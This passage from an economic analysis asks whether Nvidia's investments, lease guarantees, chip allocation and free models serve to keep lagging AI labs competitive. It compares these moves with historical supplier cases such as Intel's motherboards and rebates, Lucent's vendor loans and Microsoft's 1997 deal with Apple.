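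Outsiders can't observe v or c, but they can often see who gets help, when, and on what terms. Propping up differs from four more ordinary motives in these respects.

| Motive | Who gets help | When | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial return | Any company whose shares look cheap, even one that buys no chips | Before the shares rise | The price other investors pay |
| Creating sales | Customers that want more chips but can't raise the money | When the supplier has chips to spare | Money that the customer will spend on the supplier's chips |
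| Defence against rival chips | Customers that might switch, and cloud companies with no chip of their own | When a rival chipmaker wins an order or comes close | A promise to use the supplier's chips |
| Spreading bets | Many labs, including the leaders | Whenever a lab raises money | Similar for all |
| Propping up | Labs that are behind but could catch up | When the gap widens, and until it closes | Better than the leader could get |

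Creating sales can justify investment terms that look too generous. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on chips it could not otherwise have afforded. Those chips cost Nvidia only about $2.5 billion to make, so the deal breaks even if the shares are worth a quarter of what Nvidia paid. In a shortage, however, another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, so the shares must be worth the full $10 billion for Nvidia to break even. Nvidia had little trouble selling its chips in 2025 and 2026, so it hardly needed to finance customers to keep up current sales, but it may have wanted to secure orders for later years.

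Defence against rival chips is the motive most easily confused with propping up, because a lab that depends on Nvidia may also be behind. A supplier that wants loyal customers would keep helping the lab after it caught up, whereas one that wants a close race would stop. Only the defensive supplier would help a leading lab that was considering another chip.

### What Nvidia has given and promised

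Nvidia's shareholdings rose from $2.2 billion in mid-2024 to about $7 billion a year later and $99 billion in July 2026, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). This total overstates what Nvidia has spent on its customers, because about $30 billion of it was stock in Intel, another chipmaker, that Nvidia had bought for $5 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, put the figure for frontier labs at nearly $50 billion. At the end of July, Nvidia had promised to invest another $25 billion in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, $18 billion of it by January 2027.

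| Recipient | Support | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investment of up to $100 billion | September 2025 | Letter of intent, not binding |
| OpenAI | $30 billion of shares | February 2026 | Agreed; amount paid so far not public |
| OpenAI | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | August 2026 | Signed; first phase due in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Guarantee of up to $250 billion | 2026 | Reported talks |
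| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion of shares | November 2025 | Promised; partly completed |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | SpaceX shares worth $21 billion in June 2026 | From 2024 | Completed |
| Mistral (France) | Shares, amount not public | 2024 and 2025 | Completed |
| Reflection AI | $800 million of shares | October 2025 | Completed |
| Poolside | Up to $1 billion of shares | Late 2025 | Reported |
| CoreWeave and Nebius | $2 billion of shares each | January and March 2026 | Completed |
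| Several cloud companies | Lease guarantees of up to $3.5 billion | By January 2026 | In force |
| Several cloud companies | Promises to rent $36 billion of capacity | By July 2026 | Promised |

The first OpenAI deal explicitly tied Nvidia's investment to chip sales. Nvidia was to invest in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first $10 billion due when the first gigawatt was in place. The analyst firm New Street Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia's chips for every $10 billion that Nvidia invested. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $26 billion on those sales. Even if its OpenAI shares became worthless, Nvidia would recover its investment as long as OpenAI would not have made about 38% of those purchases without it.

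Nvidia's February 2026 investment in OpenAI was part of a $110 billion funding round in which SoftBank, a Japanese investor, invested the same amount. Investors in a round normally pay the same price per share, so there is no sign that Nvidia paid a premium.

Axios also cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia was involved in proposed partnerships and financing worth more than $750 billion. Only part of that would be Nvidia's own money at risk, and adding it to the sums above would be a mistake.

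### Chips, prices and credit

During a shortage, the cheapest way for a supplier to help a lagging lab is to deliver its chips early. Nvidia doesn't publish its delivery schedule. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that weren't ready. Holding back chips until a site is ready favours customers with finished buildings and enough electricity, which tend to be the big ones. Helping a lab get a data centre therefore also helps it get chips. Nvidia has signed about $20 billion of leases on data centres that haven't opened yet and expects to hand the leases over to other companies, so it will have some say in who gets the space.

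The limited evidence on early deliveries does not suggest favouritism. secwatch.observer lists five cloud companies that were receiving Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in November 2026: CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, but Google and Microsoft design competing chips. The list does not give quantities, however, so a company on it may still be getting fewer systems than it wants.

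Nvidia doesn't publish individual customers' prices, but its filing describes one form of discount, extra time to pay. Most customers must pay shortly after delivery. Some investment-grade customers with large data-centre projects, meaning companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, get between 90 days and a year. If a customer would otherwise borrow at 5%, a year's delay is worth about 5% of the price. A supplier that wanted to keep weak labs in the race would offer the extra time to companies with weaker finances instead, although any cautious lender would make the same choice as Nvidia.

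### What owning part of a lab changes

The February round valued OpenAI at roughly $850 billion, so Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company. Nvidia's share of each additional dollar of OpenAI's profit is therefore 3.5 cents. If OpenAI instead spends another dollar on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia makes about 75 cents of gross profit and loses at most 3.5 cents as a shareholder. Nvidia thus gains about twenty times as much from a dollar OpenAI spends on its chips as from a dollar of OpenAI's profit.

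In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that such investors remove a restraint on spending. An ordinary investor presses a startup to economise on computing, but one that also sells the computing gains when the startup spends more. Grogan's examples are Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic, but the logic also applies to Nvidia. If the argument is right, these stakes intensify the race without necessarily making it closer. However, Grogan goes too far in treating this arrangement as the main cause of rising training costs. A shareholder with 3.5% cannot set OpenAI's budget, and labs have their own reasons to buy more compute if they expect it to give them better models.

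Part-ownership could also lead Nvidia to favour one lab over another. Jing worries that Nvidia might serve the labs it has invested in before their competitors, though Jing's ProMarket article found no public evidence of favouritism. Jing worked on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI partnerships and owns Nvidia stock. Prices and deliveries are both secret, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring, but there are reasons to think Nvidia's motive for favouritism is weak.

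One reason is that Nvidia owns shares in several competing labs. Suppose an early delivery raises lab A's value by $10 billion and lowers lab B's by $8 billion. If Nvidia owns 5% of A, it gains $0.5 billion. If it also owns 5% of B, it loses $0.4 billion there, which leaves a gain of only $0.1 billion to weigh against B's anger and the lost chip sales to B. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so most of what it could gain as a shareholder by favouring one of them would be lost on its stakes in the others. It has a stronger motive to favour a lab when the labs that lose out are ones in which it has no stake. Of those, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have rich parent companies with their own chips, so the universities, non-profits and small developers that Jing is also concerned about are more vulnerable.

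Jing argues that Nvidia's legal duty to its shareholders would make favouring its own investments "not just incentivized but required". But this holds only if favouritism is profitable. Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter are more than twice what it has invested in all the labs together, and a reputation for withholding chips from some customers would put part of those sales at risk.

Owning shares in many labs may even reduce a supplier's interest in a close race, because the supplier then wants the labs' total profit to be high, and a close race can lower it. This effect is probably small for Nvidia at present, because chip sales matter much more to it than these shares do.

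### Guarantees and promises to rent

A data-centre developer has to borrow a lot of money before it can build, and lenders want to know that the future tenant will pay. A frontier lab with large losses is a risky tenant for a 20-year lease. If a rich company promises to pay when the lab can't, the developer can borrow more cheaply, and the lab gets a site it might not have got otherwise.

Nvidia made such a promise to OpenAI in August 2026, for about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres that SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. The guarantees cover defined parts of the rent and power payments. They start as each phase of the site opens, with the first probably opening in 2028. They shrink over each lease and end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will contain only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors,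 2026) says Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make good a missed payment.

The guarantee's likely cost is far below the $105 billion maximum. If there is a 10% chance that OpenAI defaults and Nvidia then has to pay half the maximum, the expected cost is about $5 billion. At New Street's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, the site would hold about $150 billion of Nvidia's products, with a gross profit of about $112 billion. If Nvidia could not sell the same systems to someone else, the guarantee would pay for itself by raising Nvidia's chance of supplying the site by about five percentage points. An increase of that size is easy to believe, since OpenAI has its own inference chip and a large agreement with AMD. Nvidia would therefore have had reason to sign even if it had no view about how close the race should be.

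Before the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported talks about a guarantee of up to $250 billion, according to Axios. The signed amount is less than half of that. Nvidia also has an option to support a further 3.8 gigawatts at the site, which would bring the total to about $199 billion at the same rate per gigawatt. Only Nvidia can exercise the option, so OpenAI can't count on it.

Nvidia also insures cloud companies against empty data centres by promising to rent unused capacity. A cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent them for several years. If the cloud company finds a customer willing to pay more, it can take the capacity back, and Nvidia's obligation falls. Nvidia may also get a share of the revenue from such customers. In an early agreement, signed in September 2025 and initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia promised that until April 2032 it would buy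 capacity CoreWeave could not sell.

These agreements may help small labs more than direct investments do. Nvidia describes the intended customers as startups, model builders, businesses, research organisations and governments. A newcomer that cannot sign a 15-year lease can rent from a cloud company for a few months. But OpenAI or Anthropic can rent the same capacity, and if they offer more, the newcomer gets none of it. Either way, Nvidia gains from having large customers with no chips of their own, because Google and Amazon steer some of their cloud business towards their own TPUs and Trainium.

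### Free models and software

Nvidia develops and gives away AI models, including Nemotron for language, Cosmos for simulating the physical world and GR00T for robots. As of July 2026, it had committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for this work and for its self-driving software. In November it announced an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, whose website is the main place where developers share open models.

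A free model like Nvidia's Nemotron helps trailing labs more than leading ones. A lab whose own model is worse can adapt Nemotron instead of paying to train one from scratch, while a lab with a better model gains little. Free models may therefore do more to narrow the gap between labs than anything else Nvidia offers, and no one at Nvidia has to choose which lab to help.

Releasing free models still does not by itself count as propping up. Anyone who runs a free model needs chips, and Nvidia can tune its models to run best on its own. Cheaper models also attract more users, which increases demand for chips. These gains could justify the expense even if the leading labs did not respond. Whether a free model narrows the gap at the frontier also depends on its quality. A model that is a year behind may keep a small developer relevant without giving OpenAI any reason to buy more chips.

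### Circular financing

When Nvidia invests in a lab and the lab buys Nvidia's chips, some of the money returns to Nvidia as revenue, an arrangement known as circular financing. Dina reports that Kress calls it a flywheel, while Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, accuses Nvidia of overreaching. Telecom equipment makers also financed their customers in the late 1990s, through heavy lending.

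The Federal Reserve discussed the practice in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. According to the Chinese-language *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed says that GPU makers often guarantee the future value of chips that borrowers pledge as security. This helps AI companies borrow to buy the chips. The Fed adds that the large cloud companies and GPU designers behind these loans usually also buy shares in the smaller companies, which creates "circular financing". It concludes that a downturn could hurt these large companies much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

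A lab might borrow $80 million to buy $100 million of chips, then default when it still owes $40 million. If the chips now sell for only $25 million, the lender loses $15 million. If the chipmaker has guaranteed that the chips will be worth $40 million, the chipmaker pays that $15 million instead. The guarantees Nvidia listed in July cover rent and power, not the value of chips, so the Fed may have had other chipmakers in mind. But Nvidia's exposure has the same weakness. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI disappoints, and Nvidia would then lose money on its guarantees, the shares it holds and its chip sales.

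The Fed estimates that seven large companies, including Nvidia, have more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not count as debt. These include over $1 trillion of leases that have not started and over $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Most of the total has little to do with helping customers. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt it from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. Nvidia alone accounts for most of that amount if the count includes the Ohio guarantees.

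Circular financing also makes Nvidia's earnings harder to interpret. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that it makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and had revenue of about $178 billion. If all of that money had come straight back as chip orders, it would have made up 24% of revenue and nearly half of the growth from the same period a year earlier. The true figure must be lower, because some of the money went to companies that supply Nvidia or had other uses for it. Guarantees and loans add to the revenue that depends on Nvidia's support, because they help customers spend money that Nvidia never handed over.

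While chips are scarce, this money probably changes who gets them more than how many Nvidia sells. A lab with $30 billion from Nvidia can outbid other customers for chips or sign longer leases. Nvidia's financing can therefore affect the race even if it creates no extra demand, and its effect depends on which labs receive it.

### Leaders, laggards or everyone?

OpenAI received $30 billion of the nearly $50 billion that Nvidia put into labs, and $105 billion of the $108.5 billion in guarantees. Anthropic, which received the next-largest known promise to a lab, is also one of the leaders. A supplier that wanted to help laggards catch up would not have chosen either lab.

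The leading labs keep overtaking one another, so even OpenAI is sometimes behind. Someone who believes in the premise could cite this in its defense, but it also means the race is already close. In the contest models, a supplier gains far too little from evening out nearly level labs to explain commitments of this size.

The timing doesn't fit either. Raman and colleagues found that the leading models were converging, so if Nvidia had been responding to a widening gap, its help should have declined. Instead, its shareholdings grew forty-five-fold in two years. Its money may have contributed to the convergence, but most of it came late, and the largest sum went to the lab with the most compute, which is an unlikely way to help the others catch up.

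Competition from other chips better predicts when Nvidia acted. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. In November Nvidia promised its investment, and Anthropic agreed to buy up to one gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia's systems. The condition that the Ohio site use almost only Nvidia's systems also protects Nvidia from rival chips. Neither deal proves that this protection was the only motive, but a supplier mainly concerned about the gap between labs would not need such conditions.

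Huang gave two reasons for the investments, one financial and the other close to defence. In September 2025 he predicted that OpenAI would become the next company worth trillions of dollars and said it was smart to invest early. In November he told investors that Nvidia's investments were meant to expand CUDA's reach. Executives have good reasons not to say that they are managing competition among their customers, so these statements are weaker evidence than the terms of the deals. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, but Kress has defended the same investments.

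PitchBook's view that Nvidia doesn't mind which lab wins explains why the company has invested in so many competitors, but not why the amounts are so unequal. OpenAI may have needed more money than the others, or been closer to building its own chip.

Two parts of the record look more like propping up. One is Nvidia's backing of xAI, now SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five big labs at the end of 2025. But AMD, a smaller chipmaker with little to gain from keeping Nvidia's customers evenly matched, also invested in xAI, in December 2024. Even if Nvidia meant to keep a laggard in the race, a good part of the chips ended up serving one of the leaders, Anthropic, which rents them from SpaceX.

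The other candidates are the newer labs. Nvidia supplied $800 million of the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised in October 2025, by far the largest share, and was in talks with Humans&, a lab founded by a former xAI researcher. The Information interprets these investments as an attempt to find customers beyond OpenAI, xAI and Meta as big customers turned to other chips. The amounts support that interpretation. OpenAI planned to spend $800 million on compute every six days in 2026. A lab with that much money is probably still too weak to make the leaders buy more chips, which is the only way Nvidia would profit from propping it up. The investment could still be a reasonable way to gain a future customer with no chip of its own, even if it had no effect on the leaders.

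## Older cases of dominant suppliers and their customers

Nvidia's deals with labs are recent and their effects may take years to appear, but older industries offer cases whose outcomes are known. Intel made it easier for small computer makers to keep up with large ones in the 1990s, then paid the large ones to stay loyal in the 2000s. Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone companies that could not repay it, and Microsoft invested in Apple when Apple was losing a billion dollars a year. These suppliers often made competition between other companies closer, but there is little sign that they did so to make the leaders buy more.

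### IBM asks for a second source

For its first personal computer, released in 1981, IBM chose a processor from Intel, then a much smaller company. IBM did not want to depend on one supplier, so it insisted on a second source, meaning another company with a licence to make the same chip. A second source protects the buyer if the first company's factory has trouble, and it gives the buyer an alternative when negotiating the price.

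AMD became the second source Intel needed. An exhibit to AMD's *Form 10-Q* from 1994 describes the arrangement. A 1976 agreement let AMD use Intel's patents and microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor, and a broader agreement followed in 1982. In such arrangements, the original maker can hand over a tape from which the second source produces masks, the stencils for printing a chip. AMD could therefore obtain products without spending time on reverse engineering.

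IBM also supported Intel directly. In a deal announced at the end of 1982, it paid $250 million for about 12% of Intel, which needed money for factories. Here a strong customer was helping a weaker supplier, the reverse of Nvidia's investments in labs.

IBM's leverage lasted only until Intel had other large customers. Companies such as Compaq were selling computers compatible with IBM's, and in September 1986 Compaq released one with Intel's new 386 processor, months before IBM did. Intel had decided not to share the 386 with AMD. Since Compaq was willing to buy a chip with only one source, IBM could no longer insist on a second, and Intel had the market almost to itself until AMD released its own version in 1991. This case best supports the idea that a supplier gains when its customers are closely matched, although Intel got this benefit simply by selling Compaq the chip, without having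 to prop it up.

AMD went to court in 1987 to force Intel into arbitration. Tech Monitor reported that the arbitrator did not find that the 1982 agreement clearly gave AMD the rights to the 386 microcode, but awarded them anyway because Intel had obstructed the agreement. An appeals panel cancelled that part of the award in 1993, and the Supreme Court of California restored it on 30 December 1994 in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp*. By then IBM had long since lost its power over Intel, but AMD, which IBM had helped to make a competitor, had become a lasting one.

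A lab that orders from AMD today could have a similar, though less direct, effect on Nvidia. A second source makes the same chip, so a customer can switch to it without changing any software, whereas a lab that leaves CUDA has to change its software.

### How Intel helped small computer makers

By 1994 Intel supplied the processors for nine out of ten PCs, according to *Computer Business Review*'s *Intel's Grip on PC Suppliers Weakens* (1994). Processors made up about 30% of the cost of a PC's components. Competition kept pushing down computer prices, but Intel protected its own margins.

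A processor needs a chipset, which connects it to the memory and other parts, and a motherboard, the circuit board that holds them all. Whenever Intel released a new processor, someone had to design both before anyone could sell a computer that used it. Intel decided the companies doing this work were too slow and started making chipsets and motherboards itself. In 1995, Yao described Intel in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report* as the world's largest chipset supplier, in a market where at least ten companies made chipsets for Intel's Pentium processor.

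Slater explained in *Intel's Predicament* (May 1994) that the gains went mainly to small computer makers. Most PC makers bought motherboards, disk drives and cases and assembled them. Compaq and IBM had their own engineers and could have built better computers than these competitors. But Intel sold many PC makers finished Pentium motherboards at attractive prices. The boards included PCI, a faster connection between a computer's parts that Intel had developed. Pentium computers soon became remarkably cheap, and Compaq and IBM lost a technical lead they might have charged extra for.

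Intel's pricing also helped small makers. Its largest customers complained that they got no more than 5% off. Suppose a large maker gets 15% off everything else it buys, while a small one gets no discounts. If Intel also gave the large maker 15% off, the large maker's components would cost 15% less than the small maker's. With only 5% off from Intel, they would cost 12% less. That three-point difference is large in a business with thin margins, and small makers liked the policy.

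According to Intel's *Ingredient Branding*, consumers hardly knew the company before it began its "Intel Inside" campaign in 1991. Intel returned a few per cent of what a computer maker spent on processors if the maker put the money towards advertisements with Intel's logo. Large and small makers could both take part, so the payments did not favour either. But Wharton (1992) argued in *Gonzo Marketing, and Other Business Apocrypha* that the logo reduced the market share of the best-known makers by making an unknown company's computer seem as trustworthy as an IBM. The best-known makers had also helped pay for the nearly 9,000 pages of advertisements that had appeared by then.

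The large makers objected. In October 1994 Compaq's chief executive, Eckhard Pfeiffer, told Intel's managers at a conference in Barcelona that Compaq might buy its processors elsewhere. He complained about Intel's small discounts, its advertising and its production of whole computers that competed with Compaq's. He was unrepentant in The Independent's *The man who saved Compaq from clones*. Compaq had already begun to buy from AMD, and *System Vendors Like Variety* (Halfhill, 1994) reported that Compaq had also invested in NexGen, a startup with a rival processor. IBM formed a partnership with another rival, Cyrix. Slater thought resentment of Intel had probably influenced Compaq as much as anything AMD offered.

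In the end this did Intel little harm. The next processors from AMD and Cyrix were late, Compaq needed Intel's best chips for its servers, and by early 1996 Compaq and Intel had made peace. Slater judged that Intel could have kept its biggest customers happier, but that the market would then have grown more slowly. Growth mattered a great deal to Intel. *Microprocessor Report*'s *Intel's New World View* (1996) explains that the company had invested so much in factories that it had to keep them full, even if this meant lower prices and profits.

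Intel's motherboards levelled the competition between its customers, but this does not count as propping up the weaker ones. The motherboards were worth their cost because they got Pentiums to users sooner, and Intel would have wanted that even if Compaq had not reacted. The closer competition led Compaq to buy chips from AMD, so Intel lost some sales for a while. A supplier that helps its weaker customers can drive the stronger ones to its rivals. Nvidia could face the same risk, because the labs most able to leave it are among the leaders.

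Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel believed it could not enter every market for other PC parts and needed many other companies to invest in them. Those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would later squeeze their profits. Intel tried to reassure them through its organisational structure, for instance by keeping the laboratory that worked with outside companies neutral. Nvidia may need to offer AI labs similar reassurance, because it sells them chips and also develops its own AI models.

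### Centrino and the laptop makers

Intel tried something similar with laptops after its marketing department predicted in 2001 that desktop computers would lose ground. It designed a low-power processor and a motherboard with built-in wireless networking, offered its board designs to laptop makers at little or no cost, and launched the package as Centrino in March 2003 (Fontana and Greenstein, 2020, *Centrino and the Restructuring of Wi-Fi Supply*).

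Supporters of the project inside Intel hoped that standard designs would make laptop makers more alike, which would reduce the makers' margins and make laptops cheaper. This is the clearest evidence in these cases that people at a dominant supplier wanted closer competition between its customers. They expected Intel to profit because cheaper laptops would sell in larger numbers, the same reasoning as in the earlier example with one public price per chip. They also hoped the brand would help Intel against AMD.

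Smaller laptop makers liked having less to design, and all of them eventually joined. Dell, the largest distributor of PCs, made money selling its own brand of wireless cards and resisted for about a year. Observers believed that its sales of cards and routers fell after it joined.

Fontana and Greenstein used certification records for 8,949 Wi-Fi products from 298 companies between 2000 and 2017. After Centrino's launch, makers of separate wireless cards became more likely to leave the market, especially if their cards went inside the computer. Companies also introduced more routers, which had become more useful now that more laptops could connect to them. Fontana and Greenstein did not measure whether laptop makers became more evenly matched, and they stress that nobody can observe how the laptop market would have developed without Centrino.

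### How Intel paid large makers to stay

While Intel was helping small laptop makers, it was paying some of the largest computer makers not to buy from AMD. The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, found in 2009 that Intel had given rebates to Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo between 2002 and 2007. The rebates required each company to buy all or nearly all of its processors for certain kinds of computer from Intel.

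Such a rebate can be very hard for a rival to match. Suppose a maker needs 100 processors at a list price of P each. Some of its customers insist on Intel, so a rival can compete for only a share s of the order. Intel takes a fraction d off the whole bill if the maker buys everything from Intel. If the maker buys the share s from the rival, it loses the rebate on the rest. Switching is worthwhile only if the rival's price is at most

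p = P × (1 − d/s).

If the rebate is 10% and a fifth of the order is open to competition, the rival has to charge half of Intel's list price, although Intel has cut its own price by only 10%. If only a tenth of the order is open, the rival has to give its chips away. According to the Commission, AMD once offered HP a million free processors, but HP took only 160,000 because it would have lost the rebate on its many purchases from Intel if it had accepted them all.

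The payments could equal a large share of a customer's income. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2010 that Intel's payments to Dell for exclusivity had grown from 10% of Dell's operating income in fiscal 2003 to 38% in fiscal 2006, and had reached 76% in one quarter. Dell settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Dell was the world's largest PC maker for much of that time, so the payments strengthened a market leader.

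The Commission also objected to what lawyers call naked restrictions. Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* describes these as payments to PC makers for cancelling or postponing computers with AMD's processors. HP, Acer and Lenovo received such payments. In a separate lawsuit, the State of New York alleged that HP had agreed to cap its sales of AMD products, and that Intel had threatened and punished HP when it launched servers with AMD's chips.

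The European case lasted much longer than the payments. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the fine in 2014. The higher court, the Court of Justice, set that judgment aside in 2017 and sent the case back. In 2022 the General Court annulled the findings on rebates because the Commission had not sufficiently proved that the rebates could shut out competitors, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2024. In 2023 the Commission set a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions, the only findings that remained. The General Court reduced it to €237 million on 10 December 2025 because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and were in some cases a year apart (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Microprocessors market*, 2025).

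The annulment concerned whether the rebates were legal, not whether Intel paid them, so they still show which customers Intel chose to help. Intel faced a stronger AMD in these years and spent its money on the customers whose departure would have hurt it most. Nvidia's largest commitments likewise went to OpenAI and Anthropic after both had made plans to use other chips. Intel's rebates kept several customers for a few years, but in November 2009 Intel settled with AMD, paying it $1.25 billion and accepting restrictions on its dealings with customers that lasted until 2019. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, added further restrictions that lasted until 2020.

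### Lucent, Nortel and the new telephone carriers

A 1996 American law opened local telephone service to competition, and hundreds of new carriers began to build networks. They needed switches and fibre-optic equipment but had little money. Lucent, the former equipment division of AT&T, and Nortel, a Canadian company, lent them some of the money they needed. Both suppliers were large, but neither dominated its market as Intel did. They competed with each other and with Cisco, and an offer of credit could win an order.

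At the height of the boom in 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Press estimates put Nortel's commitments at about $3.1 billion, or a tenth of its revenue. Some loans exceeded the price of the equipment so that carriers could also pay for construction or cover early losses.

Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which connected office buildings to telephone and internet networks by radio. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar agreed to buy most of its equipment from Lucent. As investors lost confidence in the new carriers, Winstar needed more of this money. Lucent refused a further payment in the spring of 2001, and Winstar went bankrupt that April. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so Lucent could report higher sales.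 The court ordered Lucent to return a loan repayment of about $188 million, with interest, because Lucent had used its control over Winstar to get paid ahead of other creditors. An appeals court upheld the order in 2009.

The new carriers became stronger competitors for a while. Their share of American telephone lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 10% two years later, although they leased many of these lines from the old companies. But dozens went bankrupt, and most of their equipment orders disappeared. Lucent set aside more than $3 billion for bad debts in fiscal 2001 and 2002. Its annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to $12 billion in 2002, partly because it had spun off some divisions. Nortel lost $27 billion in 2001, mainly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought, so its loans to customers explain only a small part of its collapse.

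A high margin makes lending to weak customers less reckless than it looks in hindsight, as with Nvidia's investments. Lucent's margin was a little under half. If it lent a carrier $100 million for equipment that it could not otherwise have sold, it had to recover a little over $50 million to break even. It had to recover more when the loan also paid for the carrier's construction or early losses.

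Lucent's commitments of $8.1 billion equaled about three months of its sales, as do Nvidia's guarantees, which total at most $108.5 billion. But Lucent never earned as much as $5 billion in a year, while Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in three months. At that rate, Nvidia could pay the full amount from less than five months of profit. Its profit would fall in a slump that made OpenAI default, just as Lucent's sales fell when its borrowers failed, but Nvidia would have to lose most of its business before the guarantees threatened its survival.

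The lenders wanted orders, and probably did not want closer competition between carriers for its own sake. Old carriers such as AT&T and the regional Bell companies were already buying, so additional sales could come from the new ones. A chip supplier that lends to labs to create sales could similarly make the race closer without intending to, until the loans go bad and the weaker labs fail together.

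### Microsoft's investment in Apple

Apple lost about $1 billion in its 1997 fiscal year. That August, Steve Jobs announced that Microsoft would buy $150 million of non-voting Apple shares and keep making Office for the Macintosh for five years. Apple would make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the standard browser on the Macintosh, and the two companies would license each other's patents.

Apple still had more than $1 billion in cash, so Microsoft's investment alone did not save it. Microsoft's promise to keep making Office for the Macintosh mattered more. The judge in the later US antitrust case against Microsoft found that 90% of Macintosh users who used an office suite used Microsoft's. If Microsoft had dropped the product, many of them would have had to leave Apple. For a lab that depends on one chipmaker, an assurance of future deliveries could similarly be worth more than an investment.

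One popular explanation is that Microsoft wanted to keep a competitor alive to protect itself from antitrust action. The Justice Department was already watching the company and sued it in May 1998. If so, the plan did not work very well, because the judge left Apple out of the relevant market and found that Microsoft's share would have been well above 80% even with Apple included.

Apple had also accused Microsoft of infringing its patents, and the agreement ended that dispute, so Microsoft may have invested partly to reach a settlement. Microsoft also had software to sell, and every Macintosh user was a possible customer for Office. That would have been a reason to support Apple even if Microsoft had expected no effect on competition between computer makers.

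Microsoft's best-documented motive was to displace Netscape, whose browser it saw as a threat to Windows. The judge found that Microsoft had threatened to cancel Office for the Macintosh to make Apple favour Internet Explorer, and quoted a Microsoft manager's message calling this threat the company's strongest bargaining point. A supplier whose main aim was to keep Apple in business is unlikely to have made that threat. The deal looks more like an exchange in which each side gave up something the other badly needed.

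Microsoft benefited from its 1997 deal with Apple. It got its browser onto the Macintosh, continued to sell Office there, and later converted its investment into about 18 million ordinary shares, which it sold at a profit. Apple survived and eventually became more valuable than Microsoft. However, Apple was an unusual customer because it competed with Microsoft's Windows and with the PC makers that bought Windows, so the case provides little evidence about how a supplier treats customers that compete with one another.

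### What the cases say about AI chips

The table compares the cases. In the IBM case, the powerful company was a buyer, and it made the competition between its suppliers closer.

| Case | Source of power | Who got help | Effect on competition | Result for the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, from 1981 | Largest PC maker | AMD, as second source | Closer between chipmakers | Better terms, until Compaq grew |
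| Intel, 1990s | Nine-tenths of PC processors | Mostly small PC makers | Closer between PC makers | Faster growth; some large makers tried rivals |
| Intel, 2000s | Dominant, with AMD improving | Large PC makers | Harder for AMD; unclear between PC makers | Loyalty for some years, then large payments |
| Lucent and Nortel, around 2000 | Large, but with strong rivals | New carriers | Closer, then many failures | Extra sales, then heavy losses |
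| Microsoft, 1997 | Essential software for the Macintosh | Apple | Apple survived | Browser users, software sales, gain on shares |

The strongest evidence that suppliers level competition among their customers comes from Intel in the 1990s, when it helped small computer makers in several ways and the large makers recognised what was happening. Its rebates in the 2000s are evidence against the idea. Apart from the lower margins Intel hoped for with Centrino, the help served to sell more of the supplier's product or to keep a rival out, and closer competition was a by-product.

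The number of these cases doesn't show that suppliers usually help weaker customers, because people remember them for resembling Nvidia's situation or for ending dramatically. A supplier that sold to everyone at list price and ignored the competition between its customers would not have become famous. To estimate how often dominant suppliers help weaker customers, someone would have to list such suppliers without regard to how they behaved, then look at what each one did.

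Levelling competition is also harder with AI chips than with PC processors. A small company that bought Intel's processor and motherboard had most of what it needed to match Compaq, but a lab with the same chips as OpenAI still needs researchers, data and training methods. Nvidia's free models are more like Intel's motherboards than Nvidia's chips are, because they save a weaker lab some of the work of developing a model.

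Compaq and Dell could not design a competitive processor and had to wait for AMD or Cyrix to offer one. Google already has its own chips and rents them to other labs, so Nvidia takes a greater risk when it annoys a large customer than Intel did when it annoyed Compaq. Intel could also help small PC makers directly by selling them cheap motherboards, while much of Nvidia's help has to pass through cloud companies.

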